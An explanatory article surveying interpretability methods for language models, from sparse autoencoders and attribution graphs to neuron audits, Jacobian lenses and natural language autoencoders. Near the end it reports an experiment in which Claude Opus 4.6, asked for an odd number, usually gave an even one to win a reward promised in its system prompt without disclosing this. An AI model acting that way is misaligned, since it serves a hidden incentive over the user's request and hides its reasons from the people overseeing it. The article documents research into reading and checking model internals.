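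The advantage of transcoders is that they make it easier to trace how latents influence each other. Without attention in between, a latent's contribution to a latent in a later layer is its own value multiplied by a number that depends only on the trained weights. Because that number is the same for every text, a researcher can learn something about the connection in general as well as its role in one sentence.

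Anthropic now seems to have been too optimistic in 2023, when it felt that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Retraining an SAE can produce different latents, and one concept can be split across several latents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

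### Ranking latents by their effect

To explain a three-star rating, someone has to pick out the few relevant latents from a dictionary of 100,000. Tens of latents may be active at each token in each layer, and most will have little to do with the rating.

Marks and colleagues start by measuring effects on the output. They take a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score m that says how strongly the model favours "are" over "is". The effect of a latent is

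effect = m(first input, with the latent's value copied from the second) − m(first input)

A separate run for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from slopes:

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (change in the latent's value)

If a latent goes from 0 to 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all the latents. The team averages several slopes taken between the two values, which is slower but more accurate in the early layers. A very active latent can still rank low if its slope is near zero, because the output then hardly depends on that latent.

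The ranking has no natural cut-off. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back, the researchers set a high threshold so that they could label everything above it by hand. This left 86 nodes, each of which is a latent or an SAE reconstruction error at a particular token. With everything else held at its average value, these nodes preserved about a fifth of the model's performance. A lower threshold would have preserved more of the performance but left more nodes to label.

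The 86 nodes form an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show the estimated influence of one node on another. That is still too many nodes to read as an explanation, so Marks and colleagues grouped those with similar roles. One group detects whether the subject is singular or plural, another detects the start of the phrase that separates subject from verb, and a third promotes particular verb forms. The grouped graph has two routes. In one, the subject's number directly promotes matching verbs, while in the other, the model first carries the number to the end of the intervening phrase.

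The groups make the account readable, but they come from the researcher rather than the SAE. In a graph for the restaurant review, one researcher might group the latents for long waits and rude waiters as "service", while another keeps them separate. Both summaries would fit the same arrows. An experimenter can test a group by changing all its latents at once and checking whether the output responds as expected from the label, but two different groupings may both pass this test.

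### Letting people remove what is irrelevant

SHIFT, a method from the same paper as the verb example, deals with classifiers that may have learned the wrong thing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell whether a professional biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every answer right using gender alone.

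The researchers ranked the latents by effect and kept 67. For each latent, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed the latent. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set all 55 to zero, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

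| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| With 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. Removing the latents brings the match close to that level, and further training on the original biased data brings accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Having people choose the latents worked at least as well as choosing them automatically using gender labels. The team tried to repeat the procedure with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

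No amount of the original training data could have replaced those judgements, because gender and profession predict the labels equally well in it. Only a person's statement of the classifier's purpose makes one of them irrelevant. Even with that statement, some latents would be hard to judge. A latent for maternity wards, for example, carries information about both a nurse's work and the nurse's likely gender, so two careful people might disagree about whether to remove it.

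Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as usable when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test that, since they had built the gender bias into the data and knew what to look for. A stronger test would give the latents to people told only that the task was to identify professions.

Later versions reduce the human's role. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) ranks latents by how much they help the classifier predict gender and removes the top ones, choosing the number that gives the best accuracy on profession. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) also selects latents by their connection to the unwanted feature, then has a language model filter them for interpretability. The filter made only a modest difference, as scores with and without it correlated at 0.81. These versions are quicker and suitable for comparing many SAEs.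 But someone must have already named gender to rank latents by their effect on it, and the main attraction of the original method was that it didn't require naming the feature first.

### Selecting latents that predict an outcome

A researcher with many labelled texts can use statistics to make the first selection of features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies a method of this kind, called HypotheSAEs, to questions such as which features of a restaurant review predict a low rating.

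First they train an SAE on embeddings, each of which is a list of numbers that summarises a whole text. They then predict the outcome y, here the star rating, from the latents' values Z by choosing weights w that minimise

(1/N)‖y − Zw‖² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where N is the number of texts. This technique is called the Lasso. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust λ until, say, 20 latents remain. Finally, a language model compares texts on which a latent is strongly and weakly active and writes a description of the difference. For restaurants, the results included plans to return, which predicted high ratings, and food safety problems, which predicted low ones.

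Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power can be lost when a description replaces a latent. They measure a property's separation, which is the difference in average outcome between texts that have the property and texts that don't, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. If the property is rare, the description's separation can be lower than the latent's by at most roughly 1 minus the lower of the description's precision and recall. For a latent with a separation of 0.20, a description with precision and recall of 0.95 must have a separation of at least about 0.15, but one with precision and recall of 0.80 could have none. The guarantee therefore needs very accurate descriptions, and the researchers sensibly test the finished descriptions on new texts.

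They did this to predict clicks from news headlines, star ratings from restaurant reviews, and the speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress. A language model marked which new texts fitted each description. Of 60 descriptions, 45 made a statistically significant contribution to predicting the outcome, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. On the speeches, the procedure cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while the most expensive alternative cost about $70 and took 15 hours.

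On the restaurant reviews, a method that asks a language model for hypotheses predicted the star ratings slightly better. One of its best predictors was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which says barely more than that the rating is low. The Lasso can't filter out such answers either, so a person has to decide whether a predictor is too close to the outcome to explain it.

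Researchers may also want to exclude an explanation that is correct but not the one they are looking for. If expensive restaurants get better ratings, latents for truffles and wine lists will predict ratings, but a researcher may want to know what matters among restaurants with similar prices. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers specify such background variables and accounts for them when selecting latents. The choice of variables can change which latents it selects.

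HypotheSAEs explains an outcome in the data, which may or may not be a model's behaviour. If a model's predicted star ratings replace the diners' ratings, the same procedure suggests what the model responds to. Other papers use latents to study models' writing. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that Grok-4 asks users for more context far more often than GPT-5 does, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for cues that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. All of these selections rest on correlation, so testing whether a model uses a selected feature still requires an intervention.

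### Agents that search for latents

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses language models for much of this work. A user of its system, InterpAgent, describes in ordinary words what to find, such as latents for Spanish text. One agent assembles Spanish prompts and comparison prompts, records the latents' values on each, and looks for latents that are reliably and substantially more active on the Spanish ones. A language model then screens the candidates and discards at least 96% of them.

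A second agent tests the description of a chosen latent. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, checks the results, and revises the description. One description began as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised versions added that the text had to be in informal French.

That correction matters to anyone choosing latents by their descriptions, because a search for French would have missed this one. Overall, a revised description ranked first for about 80% of latents with two of the language models tested, and for 64% with a third. This is weaker evidence for the revisions than it looks, because each original description was ranked against as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time.

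The agents make the search faster and keep a record of every test, which a person can check. The user still has to say what to look for. In one example the user asked for Spanish, and in a safety example for hazardous content involving explosives, so each feature had a name before the search began. Used this way, the method is close to those that start from a written list.

### Known and unknown concepts

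Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this difference in use explains the mixed record of SAEs. When someone already knows the concept and wants to detect it or make a model express it, simpler methods often do better. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the activation it came from, so a detector trained on latents has no more information to use than an ordinary probe. Making a model mention a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't require an SAE either, because a person can ask for it in the prompt.

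One argument is that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters. Nobody can run a probe for every concept that might affect clicks on a headline, but an SAE produces a list of candidates short enough to search. The concept itself can be familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it predicts clicks.

Their two main examples are HypotheSAEs and work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The couplet's first line ended in "grab it" and its second in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. A latent for animals in general would not have settled whether the model had planned the rhyme. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 using two latents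 that few people would have thought to list in advance, one for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 and 50.

Mistakes also do less damage in discovery than in detection. A latent that misses half the headlines expressing surprise is a poor detector, but it can still suggest surprise as a hypothesis. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise directly, without using the latent.

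Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work with known concepts, such as steering, more important, and that better SAEs may become competitive there too. The evidence on discovery is also rather thin, since it rests mainly on two examples and several of Peng's group also developed HypotheSAEs. Still, the distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the results described here. SHIFT with human judges, HypotheSAEs and the rhyme study all used latents to suggest something the researchers had not specified, although in SHIFT they had a good idea of what it would be.

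A learned dictionary can have gaps too, and its reconstruction error can indicate them, as the leftover does in Steerling-8B. This error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained. They include the error in their graphs as separate nodes with no description, so a researcher can see when something outside the dictionary has a large effect on the output.

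## Treating the network's own neurons as the features

Explanations that use an SAE's latents describe the language model only as well as the SAE does. The model's own neurons have no reconstruction error and don't change when someone repeats the analysis, so they would be the obvious features to use if people could interpret them.

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revived the idea that people can understand a network's neurons directly. In this essay, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire contrasts two approaches. Researchers can study the neurons and their connections directly and test explanations by experiment, or they can assume that the network hides a set of features, train a dictionary to extract them, and study the dictionary. The second approach makes sense if the neurons are too tangled to understand, and Cammarata argues that the field came to believe they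 are by misreading its evidence.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Cammarata helped produce that evidence when he, Chris Olah and others studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons uses each one for several unrelated purposes, seemed to explain these results.

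Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In another well-known case, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, but he reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes the messy last layer to the network's architecture. When he added newer design improvements but kept the size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

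He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, the small versions should have had many neurons that each responded to unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence about image classifiers, but it may not apply to language models, which have far more to represent.

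Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak firings the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

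Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Nanda also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. Hilton's objection would hold even if Cammarata's percentages were right, because someone can know what each neuron does without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

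### How many neurons a prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports measurements from a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Every token also passes through one shared expert.

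A neuron in this model multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u, the "gate" and "up" values, measure how far the incoming activation extends along two different directions. SiLU returns roughly g when g is large and positive, and roughly zero when g is very negative. If g = 4 and u = 3, the output a is about 11.8. If g = 4 and u = −3, it is about −11.8, and if g = −4 and u = 3, it is only about −0.2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by a and adds the result to the activation. Researchers count the neuron's positive and negative outputs separately because they arise from different inputs and push the activation in opposite directions.

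Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these outputs the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. So on average, the predictions depend mostly on the small number of neurons that fire most strongly on each token.

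Bushnaq (2024), discussing similar figures for SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that a small rise in loss can correspond to a large fall in capability. The rise here is much smaller than the ones he had in mind, but it is an average, so it could still be concentrated in a few difficult tasks.

The experiment also left the shared expert intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the shared expert's neurons too and found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. With all the neurons ranked together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise.

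The group then applied that limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so the neurons in a large model are not sparse enough to give a reader a short list. Explaining one particular choice, such as three stars rather than four, may take far fewer neurons, because the explanation doesn't have to account for everything else the model predicts.

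### Sorting a neuron's firings by job

In early studies, researchers usually judged a neuron by collecting the texts that activated it most and checking whether they had something in common. Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron mainly by its role in the network and secondarily by the similarity of those texts. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then group these small circuits into modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

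Considering a neuron's effects on later neurons can change how we interpret it. Suppose a neuron fires on "the soup was cold", "the waiter ignored us" and "a cold front from the north". The texts alone look like a mixture, or perhaps like two uses of "cold" and an unrelated complaint. If the first two firings activate later neurons that lower the predicted star rating, while the third activates neurons that promote weather words, the neuron has one mode for complaints and another for weather.

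Researchers still have to decide how finely to divide the firings. If different earlier neurons cause the soup and waiter firings, some responding to food and others to service, a finer clustering would find three modes. Researchers face the same choice when they group latents in an attribution graph. The finding that most neurons have one mode therefore applies to a particular level of detail.

### What the description tests measure

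Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each neuron in ordinary language. A judge model then tried to predict each neuron's behaviour from its description.

In the detection test, the judge had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Even a vague description can score well on this test. For example, "restaurants" is a poor description of a neuron that responds only to complaints about cold soup, but it is enough to distinguish such a complaint from a random page about tax law. Near misses, such as praise for a cold soup, would make the test harder.

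A judge that is right 95% of the time could still flag mostly wrong passages when searching ordinary text for a neuron's firings. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of those in which it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 of the rest. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

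The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers remove a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back values that the judge has guessed token by token from the description. The score is

share recovered = (loss without the neuron − loss with guessed values) / (loss without the neuron − lowest loss the test could restore)

If removing the neuron raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and the test could at best bring it back to 2.002, then 0.008 of the 0.010 increase is recoverable. Recovering the reported average of 73% would undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the whole increase. This test gives much stronger evidence than detection, because the judge has to get the strength and timing of the firings roughly right. But Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq about SAEs, objected that scores for recovered loss look misleadingly large when the baseline sets a component to zero. A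 useful comparison would be how much of the increase a one-word description could undo.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than they did anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. An agent could hardly do this without knowing what drives the neuron, but the test doesn't show what else might activate it.

The simulation covers only strong firings. Most of a neuron's influence comes from outputs above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and Tigges and colleagues find that they can describe stronger firings more precisely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B. In an automated test of interpretability, the neurons' strongest firings scored about as well as those of a transcoder's latents, but the neurons did noticeably worse when the test included weaker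 firings. The model barely needs the weak firings on average text, but a researcher investigating a rare behaviour can't assume the same.

All of these measurements depend on the choice of texts. If the corpus contained few texts about storms, the Colorado neuron would appear to have only one mode. The agents write texts that are not in the corpus, but they base them on the existing description, so these texts are unlikely to reveal a mode that the description left out. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody anticipated, so results on familiar text reveal little about its value. The post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to break a model's safety rules, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

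Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more selective because the router determines which tokens reach them. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering of the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not hold there.

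### When a job is not a human-relevant feature

A neuron can have a single, well-understood function that doesn't explain what people want to know about the model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this neuron to argue for judging neurons by what they contribute to the output. An older automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John. Judged by its output, the neuron does one thing, but someone who asks why the model answered "John" learns almost nothing from being told that it fired. The useful explanation is that the question was about a Gospel, and that explanation depends on earlier neurons.

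Shone and Dunlap also report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated texts, because the two sides of the dispute are partly measuring different things. The John neuron, for example, fires on unrelated texts and still passes their test.

Other jobs may be relevant but hard to recognise. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees no pattern in a few examples, although the model is using a valid concept. Sorting firings by circuit could show that they belong together, but the researcher would still need some physics to name them.

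A neuron's job can also be too broad for the question, as with a neuron for "personal details" when an employer is asking about gender. The job criterion identifies units the model uses, so a person still has to check whether any of them correspond to the question. When they do, neurons can be convenient because they need no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

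### What a learned dictionary adds to the neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski later studied how much of a learned dictionary duplicates individual neurons. In 13 transcoders, they looked for latents whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. Such latents were rare in early layers, but in late layers they typically accounted for about half or more of all latent activity, although they made up a much smaller part of the dictionary.

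The neuron-like latents were also the most reproducible. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points, most latents that appeared in both runs matched neurons. Making the dictionary larger barely helped. With a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 neuron poles in the layer. Many of the other latents had hardly moved from their random starting positions, at least with one of the two training methods. If a feature should survive retraining, a large part of these dictionaries fails the test, while neurons pass automatically because retraining a transcoder doesn't change them.

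Neurons didn't perform better in every comparison. With only its strongest neurons active, Gemma 3 4B predicted text badly until the researchers trained a small correction to the layer's output. With the correction, its predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with a transcoder. Using neurons therefore still required a trained component in this case, though a much simpler one than a dictionary.

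Transcoders were far better than neurons at capturing very specific features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best unit and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with the transcoder and for almost none with neurons. The neurons of a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them, reached 20.1%. Someone auditing restaurant ratings might care about a phrase like "food poisoning", and a transcoder is more likely to have a unit for it. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model itself represents such features.

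They also found a case in which the neurons do seem mixed. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it has no dedicated neuron for red in the layer they studied. Three neurons fire, and each also responds to other things. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into a latent that responds only to red. When a neuron fires together with this latent, those firings form a separate cluster from its other firings. Sorting each neuron's firings into modes might find the same cluster, but the researcher would still have three partial detectors of red instead of the transcoder's single latent.

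## Reading activations out in words without a list of features

Annotated concepts, SAE latents and neurons each give researchers a fixed set of units for building explanations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that an explanation can't include a concept the set doesn't cover. A language model turns activations into words whenever it writes, so some researchers try to translate activations from the middle of the model in a similar way. If this works, researchers won't need to list features first.

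### The vocabulary as a list

The simplest translations produce single words. After its last layer, a language model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

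logit lens(h) = W_U · norm(h)

Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as finding which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The results make sense in late layers, but in earlier ones the model often represents the same content along different directions, so the top words can be meaningless.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens corrects for the change of directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the researchers measure how a small change to each number in an activation changes the numbers in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, then read out

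Jacobian lens(h) = W_U · norm(J h)

Suppose an activation is (2, 0), and the rows of W_U for "soup" and "service" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "soup" a score of 2 and "service" a score of 0. But suppose raising the activation's first number by 1 at this layer raises the final layer's first number by only 0.1 on average, and its second by 0.9. Then J h is (0.2, 1.8), and the Jacobian lens ranks "service" first.

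Later tokens matter because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the sentence, the top words in the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers. Anthropic also reports that "ERROR" appears in the readout when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer, but when the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it named rugby.

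The Jacobian lens still uses a list of features, which is the model's vocabulary. Engineers design vocabularies to split text efficiently, so "slow service" has no token of its own. The Chinese model Qwen has tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and the review's author and two colleagues found phrases such as "what does it mean" among the top readouts for ambiguous lines of text. After a line of verse about a drummer boy, these phrases appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". The team suspects that English-speaking models represent something similar, which the lens can't show because no single English token expresses it. When the researchers suppressed the phrases, Qwen became worse at working out the context of ambiguous text, a result they describe as preliminary.

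The lens also shows only what a model is ready to say. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage that called for an adjective next, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. The word did appear when the model had to name the next word's part of speech in the same passage. An employer who doesn't find "gender" in a readout therefore can't conclude that the screening model ignores gender. In Anthropic's tests, combinations of up to about 25 word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. These combinations had a large effect on what the model could report, but much of its other processing continued without them.

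The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen using only 25 prompts. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. This is a weak objection because the Jacobian lens is designed to include words the model might say later, but it shows that the newer lens isn't better for every purpose.

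Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revision called the J++ lens. They found that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average. The new lens groups similar activations, computes a separate J for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. People still have to decide which readouts are poor and which words are spurious.

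### Concepts of more than one token

Suppose a model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity is so strong that light can't escape. It should represent the concept of a black hole before it answers "event horizon". In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, though that word could equally be the start of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces *Concept Lens*, which has the model complete such first words into phrases while it can see the original text. The method then makes a direction for each candidate phrase by having the model read the phrase followed by a neutral sentence, and ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original activation. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the Jacobian lens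 and 54.5% with a variant called the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for an older method that starts from a fixed list of concepts.

Most failures happened before the ranking, because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it themselves, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. Matching an activation to a phrase is apparently much easier than generating the phrase, so even this method depends heavily on a good list of candidates.

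### Asking a model about an activation

A second model can also take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. Early methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert the activation into a prompt and ask a model to describe it. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the model to do this.

Correct answers to train on are hard to find because nobody knows in general what an activation represents. LatentQA uses conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the answer. In one example, a user asks an assistant to build a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers take activations from the conversation and ask the model being trained how the assistant engages the user. The right answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues call such question-answering models activation oracles, and found that they improve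 if they first learn to reconstruct text from activations.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) compared these methods on short texts such as news items and tweets. A judge model gave each answer about a text's main point or details a score from 0 to 1. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, scored 0.03 and 0.12, while the trained ones, activation oracles and LatentQA, scored 0.42 and 0.48. Training clearly helps, at least for recovering what the text said.

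With an oracle, researchers don't have to train a new probe for every concept, but they do have to think of the question. The question can also give away the answer. An oracle asked whether a restaurant reviewer is unhappy with the service could answer yes because many reviewers are. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names.

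To fix this, Zhao and colleagues use one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation without seeing a question, and another to answer questions using only the reconstruction. They reward the first model for preserving the main point, the details, and names and numbers. This raised the overall score to about 0.61, although 28% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. A reader can inspect the text used to produce an answer, but the method is designed to recover the input, which a researcher usually already has.

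### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need neither questions nor known answers. Like an SAE, an NLA is trained to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is English text.

It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation h takes the place of one token in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs. The second part, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation. It runs the text through the model's layers up to the one that h came from, then applies a learned linear transformation to produce a new activation, AR(z). Training tries to minimise

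loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E means the average over many activations and explanations, and the team first scales every activation to length 1.

Training the reconstructor is straightforward because the original activation is the correct output. Training the verbalizer is harder because no one has written correct explanations for it to learn from. For the open models, the team samples several explanations of each activation and uses reinforcement learning to make the better ones more likely. If the reconstructor's error is 0.3 with one explanation and 0.1 with another, training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the second.

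The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the text, would score 0.

The loss does not require the text to be readable, and in early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The team therefore first trains the verbalizer to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, and trains the reconstructor to rebuild the activations from those summaries. This warm start brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training then raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting style.

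### Evidence from edits and audits

To test whether an explanation is connected to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit. At the end of the first line, the NLA's explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the couplet ended in the new rhyme, as in "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were incoherent.

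Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its system prompt promised a reward for even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference, which made odd answers much more common. A random direction had less effect. Because the edit didn't involve a number, this is better evidence that the explanation reflected something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

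NLAs also gave researchers an unexpected clue to why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Well before the model replied, the explanations kept describing the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

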